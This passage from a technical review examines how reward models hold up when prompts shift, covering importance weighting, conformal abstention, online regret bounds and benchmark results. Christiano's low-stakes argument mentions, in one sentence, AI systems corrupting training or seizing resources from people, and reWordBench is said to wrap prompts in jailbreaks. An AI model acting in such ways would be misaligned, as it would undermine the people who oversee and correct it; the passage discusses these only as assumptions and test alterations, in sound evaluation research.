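deployment pairs, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. In the medical example, 100,000 pairs are worth about 3,960. Tibshirani and colleagues call the version of this formula computed from a sample, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, a popular heuristic. It is slightly optimistic for this reward model, whose true figure is about 3,000, because the errors vary most on the medical prompts, which have the largest weights.

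The variance also matters for a formal bound. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each term, 0 to 50, and gives a margin of 0.21 for 100,000 pairs. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance and gives 0.034. Both figures assume that the weights are exactly right and that the reward model did not depend on the pairs.

### When weighting helps

Weighted training helps when the class leaves out the true reward, as in the earlier example with a single weight for length. If the class includes the true reward and the pairs determine all the weights, weighted training mostly adds noise.

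A compromise is to cap the weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap can speed up convergence in kernel ridge regression. In the medical example, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 3,960 to about 28,700, but the reward model then trains as if a sixth of deployment prompts were medical, when half are.

Weighting may have little effect on large networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weights influenced a deep classifier early in training, but the influence faded once the network had separated the classes. A network that fits every example has almost no loss left to reweight. A reward model can't fit every noisy preference label without overfitting, so the weights may matter more if training stops early.

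*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models for a target dataset by weighting human preference pairs from mixed sources. The method is also meant to handle noisy labels, so an improvement could come from cleaner data as well as from a better match to the target prompts.

### Reweighting as the policy changes

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama use importance weights against a different shift in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As RLHF changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones that people compared. Their method pauses the training of the policy, gives more weight to preference pairs whose responses the current policy would be likely to write, and retrains the reward model. It needs no new labels. If $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the responses and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight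 of a pair is

$$\frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The language models supply these probabilities, so the method needs no classifier. The method assumes that prompts come from the same distribution throughout, so the probability of the prompt cancels from each weight. This corrects for new responses but not for new prompts. To correct for both, a developer would have to multiply each weight by an estimated density ratio for the prompt.

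Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess log-loss on the current policy's responses. The bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but it is proportional to the largest weight, which can be very large for whole responses. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5 per cent more likely, the ratio of new to old probability is about 130 for one response and about 17,000 for two such responses. In their language-model experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01. This makes the weights almost equal, and the theorem for exact weights no longer applies.

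They tested the method on summarising posts and answering short chatbot requests, using a strong existing reward model in place of human labellers. For summaries by a model with 1 billion weights, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9 per cent with ordinary RLHF to 73.6 per cent with three rounds of training, averaged over three runs. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, it rose from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent in a single run. The gains on chatbot requests were about 3 points.

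Most of this improvement may come from the method's change to the RLHF penalty rather than from the reweighting. The changed penalty keeps each round's policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a comparison with one run per method, the win rate was 59.6 per cent for ordinary RLHF, 67.5 per cent with only the penalty changed, 68.6 per cent for the full method with two rounds, and 71.7 per cent with three. Ackermann and colleagues also used exact weights in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. There, the retrained reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and training came close to the best reward. This is better evidence for the weighting itself, but the problem is far simpler than scoring text.

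### Letting a reward model abstain

A developer can use labelled pairs held out from training, called a calibration sample, to decide when to trust a reward model's ranking. Conformal prediction does this with few assumptions about the model. For each calibration pair, the developer subtracts the preferred response's score from the rejected response's score. The difference is negative if the model agrees with the labeller. The developer then finds a threshold $t$ that 90 per cent of these differences do not exceed. For a new pair, the method returns only the higher-scoring response if the scores differ by more than $t$, and otherwise returns both. If the new pair comes from the same distribution as the calibration sample, the returned set contains the labeller's choice at least 90 per cent of the time, apart from a small correction for sample size.

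Under prompt shift, Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration pair by its density ratio before finding the threshold. Suppose the rejected response outscores the labeller's choice by more than $t$ in a fraction $0.6e^{-t}$ of medical pairs and $0.1e^{-t}$ of others, which matches the earlier error rates. Without weights, the threshold is 0.05 and the returned set omits the labeller's choice in 33 per cent of deployment pairs. Weighting raises the threshold to 1.25 and reduces these omissions to 10 per cent.

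The 10 per cent is an average over deployment prompts. In the example, the set leaves out the labeller's choice in 17 per cent of medical pairs and 3 per cent of others. The method also does not make the rankings more accurate, since a reward model that always returned both responses would meet the guarantee. For numerical outcomes, Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method whose guarantee holds for each individual input, whatever the distribution, must give intervals of infinite expected length.

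The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give worse coverage. The calculation also includes the new prompt's own weight, so small samples are useless for prompts with a high ratio. With 400 calibration pairs, four of them medical, a new medical prompt carries 11 per cent of the total weight. The threshold for 90 per cent coverage is then infinite, so the model always returns both responses.

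Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, aiming for 90 per cent coverage after an artificial shift. Average coverage was 82.2 per cent without weights, 90.8 per cent with the true weights and 91.0 per cent with estimated ones. The inputs had only five dimensions, so the weights were much easier to estimate than weights for prompts.

If the estimated weights are wrong, the guarantee holds for a different distribution $\hat Q$, and coverage on the true distribution $Q$ can be lower by as much as the total variation distance between the two. Suppose the classifier gives medical prompts half the weight they should have relative to other prompts. The calibration is then done as if a third of deployment prompts were medical, when half are. The distance is 0.17, and the guarantee falls from 90 to 73 per cent. In the example, the actual coverage would be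 87 per cent.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise states the result for a known ratio and unchanged labelling. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the deployment distribution must not depend on the calibration data. This condition fails if a developer uses the calibration results to choose which prompts to collect next, and the developer then needs different weights.

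### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses labelled examples to choose a system prompt, the instruction a developer adds to every user's message. The method returns only system prompts whose risk it can bound below a chosen limit. The risk can be the average loss, a quantile of the loss or a measure of inequality between users. The guarantee holds with a stated probability over the draw of the labelled sample, so it covers most individual samples rather than an average over them.

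Their extension to prompt shift needs labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled prompts from the new one. A classifier supplies an interval for each density ratio. If the two densities are smooth enough, all the intervals contain the true ratios with probability at least $1-\delta_w$. The method then keeps each of the $n$ labelled examples with probability $\hat w(x)/b$, where $\hat w(x)$ is the midpoint of the interval and $b$ is an upper limit on the midpoints. On average, $n/b$ examples remain, and they resemble a sample from deployment. The method computes a bound from these examples, then loosens it to account for the width of the intervals. The final bound fails with probability at most $\delta+\delta_w$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability of the bound on the retained sample.

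In the medical example, discarding pairs this way would leave about 2,000 of the 100,000, half of them medical. Weighting all the pairs instead gives an effective sample size of about 3,960, roughly twice as large. However, standard bounds for independent data apply to the pairs that are kept.

Zollo and colleagues tested the extension with 40,000 scored examples of ordinary chatbot use and 38,961 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. A bound on the median toxicity score that ignored the shift failed, at 0.00078 against an observed 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.015 held but was about 19 times the observed value. Bounding the median also leaves half of the responses unconstrained, and Zollo and colleagues note that their guarantees do not cover each individual.

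A developer could apply the same procedure to a reward model, with its ranking error as the loss. Zollo and colleagues used a learned reward model to score how helpful the responses were, but their bounds do not cover that model's error.

A developer who can label pairs from deployment does not need to estimate density ratios. A held-out test on 2,000 such pairs measures the error of a fixed reward model to within 0.030. But the result applies only to the prompts users were sending when the developer collected the pairs.

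### Labels that keep arriving

Online learning deals with prompts that keep changing. In each round, a pair of responses arrives, the algorithm picks a reward model from the class $H$ to rank them, and a labeller then reveals the preferred response. The pairs may follow any sequence, even one that depends on the algorithm's earlier choices. The algorithm's regret is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the single best model in $H$, chosen after all the labels have been revealed.

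The standard algorithm for a finite class, exponential weights, starts every model with a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta}$ each time the model misranks a pair. In each round, it picks a model at random with probability proportional to the weights. Let $p_t$ be the probability that it makes an error in round $t$, and let $L$ be the number of errors that the best model makes over $T$ rounds. The total weight starts at $|H|$ and ends at no less than $e^{-\eta L}$, the weight of the best model. Each round multiplies the total by at most $e^{-\eta p_t+\eta^2/8}$, by the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality. Frequent errors therefore force the total down quickly, but it can't fall below the weight of the best model, and this limits how many errors the algorithm can make. Multiplying the factors for all the rounds together gives

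$$\sum_{t=1}^T p_t\le L+\frac{\ln|H|}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With the best choice of $\eta$, the average excess error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2T}}.$$

For a million reward models and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.026, and each error lowers a model's weight by about 10 per cent.

The proof does not assume independent pairs, a fixed distribution of prompts or a bounded density ratio, but it still needs a limit on the class of reward models. For a reward model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 1,970, which is as vacuous as the finite-class bound. No algorithm has a useful bound for the infinite class of difficulty cut-offs described earlier. For linear rewards, however, online gradient descent keeps the average excess log-loss over 10,000 rounds below 0.02 for any number of weights, provided the feature and weight vectors each have length at most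 1.

Labelling every pair is also expensive, but a random sample can be enough. If the developer labels each pair with a fixed probability and expects $m$ labels in total, a version of the algorithm has an expected average excess error of at most $\sqrt{2\ln|H|/m}$, provided that the sequence does not depend on which pairs are labelled. For the million models, with about 10,000 labels over a million comparisons, this bound is 0.053.

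An algorithm with small regret can still have a large error on some kinds of prompt. Suppose the class contains only two reward models, one that ranks all coding pairs correctly and all medical pairs wrongly, and one that does the reverse. On 9,000 coding pairs followed by 1,000 medical pairs, the better model makes 1,000 errors. An algorithm that uses this model throughout has zero regret but misranks every medical pair.

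The developer can instead compare the algorithm with schedules that switch once from one model to another. A million models and 10,000 possible switching times give at most $10^{16}$ schedules, and treating each schedule as a candidate raises the bound only to 0.043. The best schedule makes no errors here, so the algorithm makes at most about 430 errors on average, though all of them could still fall on medical pairs.

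### Relying on averages

Paul Christiano argues in *Low stakes alignment* that guarantees on average performance are enough when no small group of decisions matters much. A developer then does not have to anticipate new prompts. The system may behave badly for a while when the prompts change, but the developer keeps collecting data and retraining, and the total harm in the meantime is small.

To make this precise, he defines the stakes $\rho$ as the most that any one decision can change the final outcome, and the latency $k$ as the number of decisions that pass before new data can affect the system. The goal is for total utility over $T$ decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most order $\rho k\sqrt T$. With $\rho=1$ and a million decisions, this is about 1,000 for $k=1$ and 100,000 for $k=100$, ignoring constants. Slow retraining can therefore remove much of the benefit.

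Christiano notes that gradient descent has a proven regret bound of this kind only for convex losses, so it doesn't cover neural networks. He expects something similar to hold for them, on the heuristic argument that a failure to find the best weights should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike. He also assumes at first that the developer can compute the utility of each decision exactly, which isn't true of a learned reward. Regret measured against human labels is weak evidence of quality if the labellers can't judge the responses.

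The main objection is that some errors are rare and irreversible. With a million reward models and a million rounds, the online bound allows about 2,600 excess errors. If one of them leads a patient to take a fatal dose, later retraining does not undo it. Giving such errors a larger loss does not help, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If one kind of error has 10,000 times the loss of an ordinary one, the bound allows an average excess loss per decision equal to about 26 ordinary errors.

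Christiano excludes these cases by assumption. His definition of low stakes requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people, and he treats handling catastrophes as the other half of the alignment problem. He also warns that a low-stakes situation can still be unsafe, since it could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

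Whether the assumption holds for a reward model depends on where its errors take effect. One misranked response during training barely changes the policy, and the developer can test the policy before release. But that test can miss a consistent error on a rare kind of prompt, and the error can then affect a deployed policy whose actions nobody can reverse.

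## Measured accuracy of reward models on unfamiliar prompts

A reward model's error on new prompts may be much smaller than the theoretical bounds allow. Measuring the effect of prompt shift alone requires training the model on one set of prompts and testing it on another, with the same language models writing the responses and the same people labelling them. The main recent benchmarks also change the responses, the labelling or the difficulty, so a fall in accuracy has several possible causes.

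### New prompts or harder questions?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. About 70 per cent are previously unreleased questions that people had sent to chatbots, whereas the older RewardBench reused prompts from existing evaluations. Most of the responses come from 20 language models. Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one.

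Much of that drop could come from the format. On RewardBench, a model chooses the better of two responses, while on RewardBench 2 it mostly chooses the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 91 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. It then picks the correct response out of four with probability $0.91^3\approx0.75$, a fall of 16 points with no loss of accuracy on pairs. Without the independence assumption, a model that scores 75 per cent could rank anywhere from 75 to 92 per cent of pairs correctly, because each failure involves one to three misranked pairs.

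Malik and colleagues also deliberately made the questions harder. In one domain, they added a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter "u", and included one response that obeys it and three that don't. Comparing the two benchmarks therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the change in prompts, which would require old and new prompts of equal difficulty in the same format.

They also used 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B, with RLHF. Results fell significantly when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used in RLHF. But changing the collection also changes the responses and labels, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of prompt shift either. Results fell even further when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, including when the reward model had high benchmark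 accuracy.

### Law and other languages

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, tested existing reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers that about 30 language models wrote to Chinese legal questions. They do not report accuracy on familiar prompts for comparison, but several of the reward models they tested also appear in the RewardBench 2 results. The table compares the accuracies, in per cent, of two of these models from the same series.

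| Reward model | RewardBench 2 (four responses) | Legal pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 78.1 |

A model that picks the best of four responses has ranked it above each of the other three, so its accuracy on pairs is at least as high as its best-of-four score. The Llama-based model's accuracy on pairs is therefore at least 13 points lower on the legal questions than on the general prompts. It did better than the Qwen-based model on general prompts but worse on legal ones, perhaps because Qwen handles Chinese better. The two benchmarks differ in subject, language, responses and labelling method, so the size of the drop cannot be attributed to legal prompts alone.

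Translated benchmarks test models on the same questions in different languages. M-RewardBench is a professional translation of RewardBench into 22 languages, and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) uses it to compare how four reward models score the same content across languages. But translation changed the responses as well as the prompts, as *CroCo* (2026) notes. In a related test, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) measured 25 decision models on the same items in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but by 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. The models' confidence mostly fell by less than their accuracy, so a developer could not rely on low confidence to detect the loss of accuracy.

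In an early experiment, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of changing prompts and responses separately (*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*). They used a public reward model whose training data included English posts and summaries, and machine-translated test examples into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3 per cent in English, 70.3 per cent with only the prompts translated, 65.7 per cent with only the responses translated, and 64.4 per cent with both.

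So changing the prompts alone lowered accuracy by 2 points. The result comes from one small model on one task, in three languages fairly close to English, and the paper does not give the number of test pairs. It is also unusual for the prompt and answer to be in different languages, since someone who writes in French normally gets an answer in French.

### Reworded prompts

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench examples in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or changing the format of an answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a reward model they trained in the ordinary way, and the drop in percentage points from paraphrasing alone.

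| Category | Original | All alterations | Drop from paraphrasing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 |

The questions stay the same, so harder subject matter cannot explain these drops. Most of the alterations, including paraphrasing, change both the prompt and the responses. A few change only the prompt, such as by encoding it with a simple letter-substitution cipher or wrapping it in a jailbreak, but the averages include both kinds. The alterations are also deliberate attempts to confuse the model, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary users' prompts.

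Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an example and its paraphrase differently. On difficult chat pairs, the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy across all alterations, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, although paraphrases were the only alteration used in training. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs from 70.6 to 66.4 per cent.

### When the prompt hardly matters to the score

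Translating prompts had a small effect, possibly because the prompt had little influence on the scores in the first place, which would be less reassuring than robustness. LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random, and accuracy fell by less than they expected even when the prompts had become completely random.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model. The researchers took pairs of responses from the model's training data and scored them with prompts from other examples. The reward differences stayed centred around their original values, although the responses no longer answered the prompts.

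A reward model can reach a low training loss without using the prompt. Suppose 95 per cent of training prompts ask for detail and people prefer the longer response, while 5 per cent ask for brevity and people prefer the shorter one. A reward model that always scores the longer response higher ranks 95 per cent of pairs correctly, both in training and on held-out pairs from the same source. If half of deployment prompts ask for brevity, its accuracy there is 50 per cent. A flexible network can also fit the other 5 per cent of training pairs by memorising their responses, since each response usually appears in only one pair. Using the prompt would then barely reduce the training loss further.

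Mao and colleagues split the reward difference for a pair into a prompt-related part $\Delta_1$ and a prompt-free part $\Delta_2$:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\Delta_1(x,y_1,y_2)+\Delta_2(y_1,y_2).$$

They choose $\Delta_2$ so that, once it is subtracted, the model has no average preference between the two responses over the prompts $x'$ that could have led to them:

$$\mathbb E_{x'\mid y_1,y_2}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x',y_1)-r(x',y_2)-\Delta_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12.$$

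The left-hand side falls as $\Delta_2$ rises, so a binary search finds the solution without a second reward model. Sampling prompts from the dataset and weighting each by the probability that it would produce the two responses gives an estimate of the average.

For example, suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the reward difference is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Then $\Delta_2=2$, and $\Delta_1$ is 1 on the first prompt and $-1$ on the second. If people prefer the second response on the second prompt, the prompt-related part has the right sign there, but the prompt-free part outweighs it, so the model ranks the pair wrongly.

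Their training method uses this split to decide which pairs to learn from. Taking $y_1$ as the preferred response, it computes $\Delta_2$ for each pair in a batch, divides the values into a low and a high cluster, and keeps a moving average of the boundary as a threshold. It updates the network on pairs below the threshold and puts the others back for a limited number of later attempts. In the length example, pairs whose prompts ask for brevity have a negative $\Delta_2$, because the model's preference for length contradicts their labels. The method therefore gives them priority over pairs whose labels length alone can predict.

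Mao and colleagues trained reward models on 300,000 preference pairs and averaged the results over three runs. Their method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72 per cent with ordinary training to 82 per cent for a model built on Llama-3-8B, and from 66 to 75 per cent for one built on Mistral-7B. They also tested a dataset with conflicting labels. They copied half of the training examples, added an instruction to make the response as long or as short as possible, and reversed the label accordingly. With ordinary training, adding these pairs lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 52.0 to 46.4 per cent. Their method reached 51.6 per cent on the same data.

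These gains are evidence that the choice of training pairs matters on new data. They do not measure how much accuracy falls when prompts change, because RewardBench's responses also differ from those in the training data. The decomposition is also weak for long responses. A detailed answer may fit only the prompt it was written for, so exact weights would put nearly all the probability on that prompt. The equation then makes $\Delta_2$ equal to the whole reward difference, even if the model used the prompt correctly. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their additive form may not suit every reward model and dataset.

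Removing the prompt can also leave a reward model's scores largely unchanged for a harmless reason. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models trained to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, rather than which solution people prefer. Using such a model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4 to 66.5 per cent. With the question deleted from the model's input, accuracy was still 66.1 per cent. A worked solution often repeats enough of the problem to be checked without it, so the deleted question may have added little information. Changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than deleting the question did.

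Preferences that depend only on the response can also carry over to new prompts. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) reports that reward models did remarkably well under extreme shifts, partly because they gave higher scores to text to which a language model assigns high probability. For the same reason, they scored responses that resembled internet text above responses that followed instructions.

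### What an average accuracy leaves out

If the preference data contained no French prompts, a change-of-measure bound is vacuous for them, meaning that it guarantees nothing about the reward model's accuracy. But LeVine and colleagues found that translating the prompts into French lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so a vacuous bound is a poor predictor of how accurate a particular reward model will be.

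The missing coverage coefficient cannot be calculated from this drop in accuracy. The error rate rose from 27.7 to 29.7 per cent, a factor of 1.07, but that is the ratio for one trained model, and the coefficient is the largest ratio over every function in the class. Another training run could produce a model with the same error rate in English and a much higher one in French. The ratio also depends on label noise. If even the true reward function disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels in both languages, the model's excess error would have risen from 2.7 to 4.7 percentage points, a factor of about 1.7.

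Accuracy on pairs also does not measure how well a reward model compares responses to different prompts, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged. This matters when developers use the model to select training data from many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained two versions of a reward model with 1.7 billion weights on human ratings. The second version also learned the average rating for each prompt. On 1,123 held-out prompts, the second version was slightly less accurate on pairs, at 75.3 per cent against 76.1 per cent. But when each version selected the top 30 per cent of all responses, the second version's selection had a mean rating 0.12 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4.

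Benchmark accuracy is an average over prompts, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that it can mislead when the prompts or responses in RLHF differ from those in the benchmark. The reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7 on RewardBench 2, which weights its six domains equally, but only 37.2 on the 160 prompts with precise instructions. If every prompt counted equally, the overall score would be 83.0, and leaving out those 160 prompts would raise it to 87.3. If half the prompts in deployment contained such instructions, the same figures would give a score of about 62.

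This weakness is visible because Malik and colleagues report each domain separately. Failures on smaller groups can go unnoticed in overall accuracy. If medical questions about children make up 1 per cent of a test with 2,000 pairs, and accuracy on them falls from 90 per cent to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, well within the sampling margin of 3 points.

A developer can list the groups of prompts that matter and test the reward model on each one. For 100 groups, 2,000 independent pairs from each would be enough to estimate every group's error, with 95 per cent confidence that all 100 estimates are within 0.046 of the true values, but this takes 200,000 labelled pairs. The result also covers only the groups on the list. Two reward models with identical scores on all 100 groups could still rank every pair in opposite orders on a kind of prompt that was left out.
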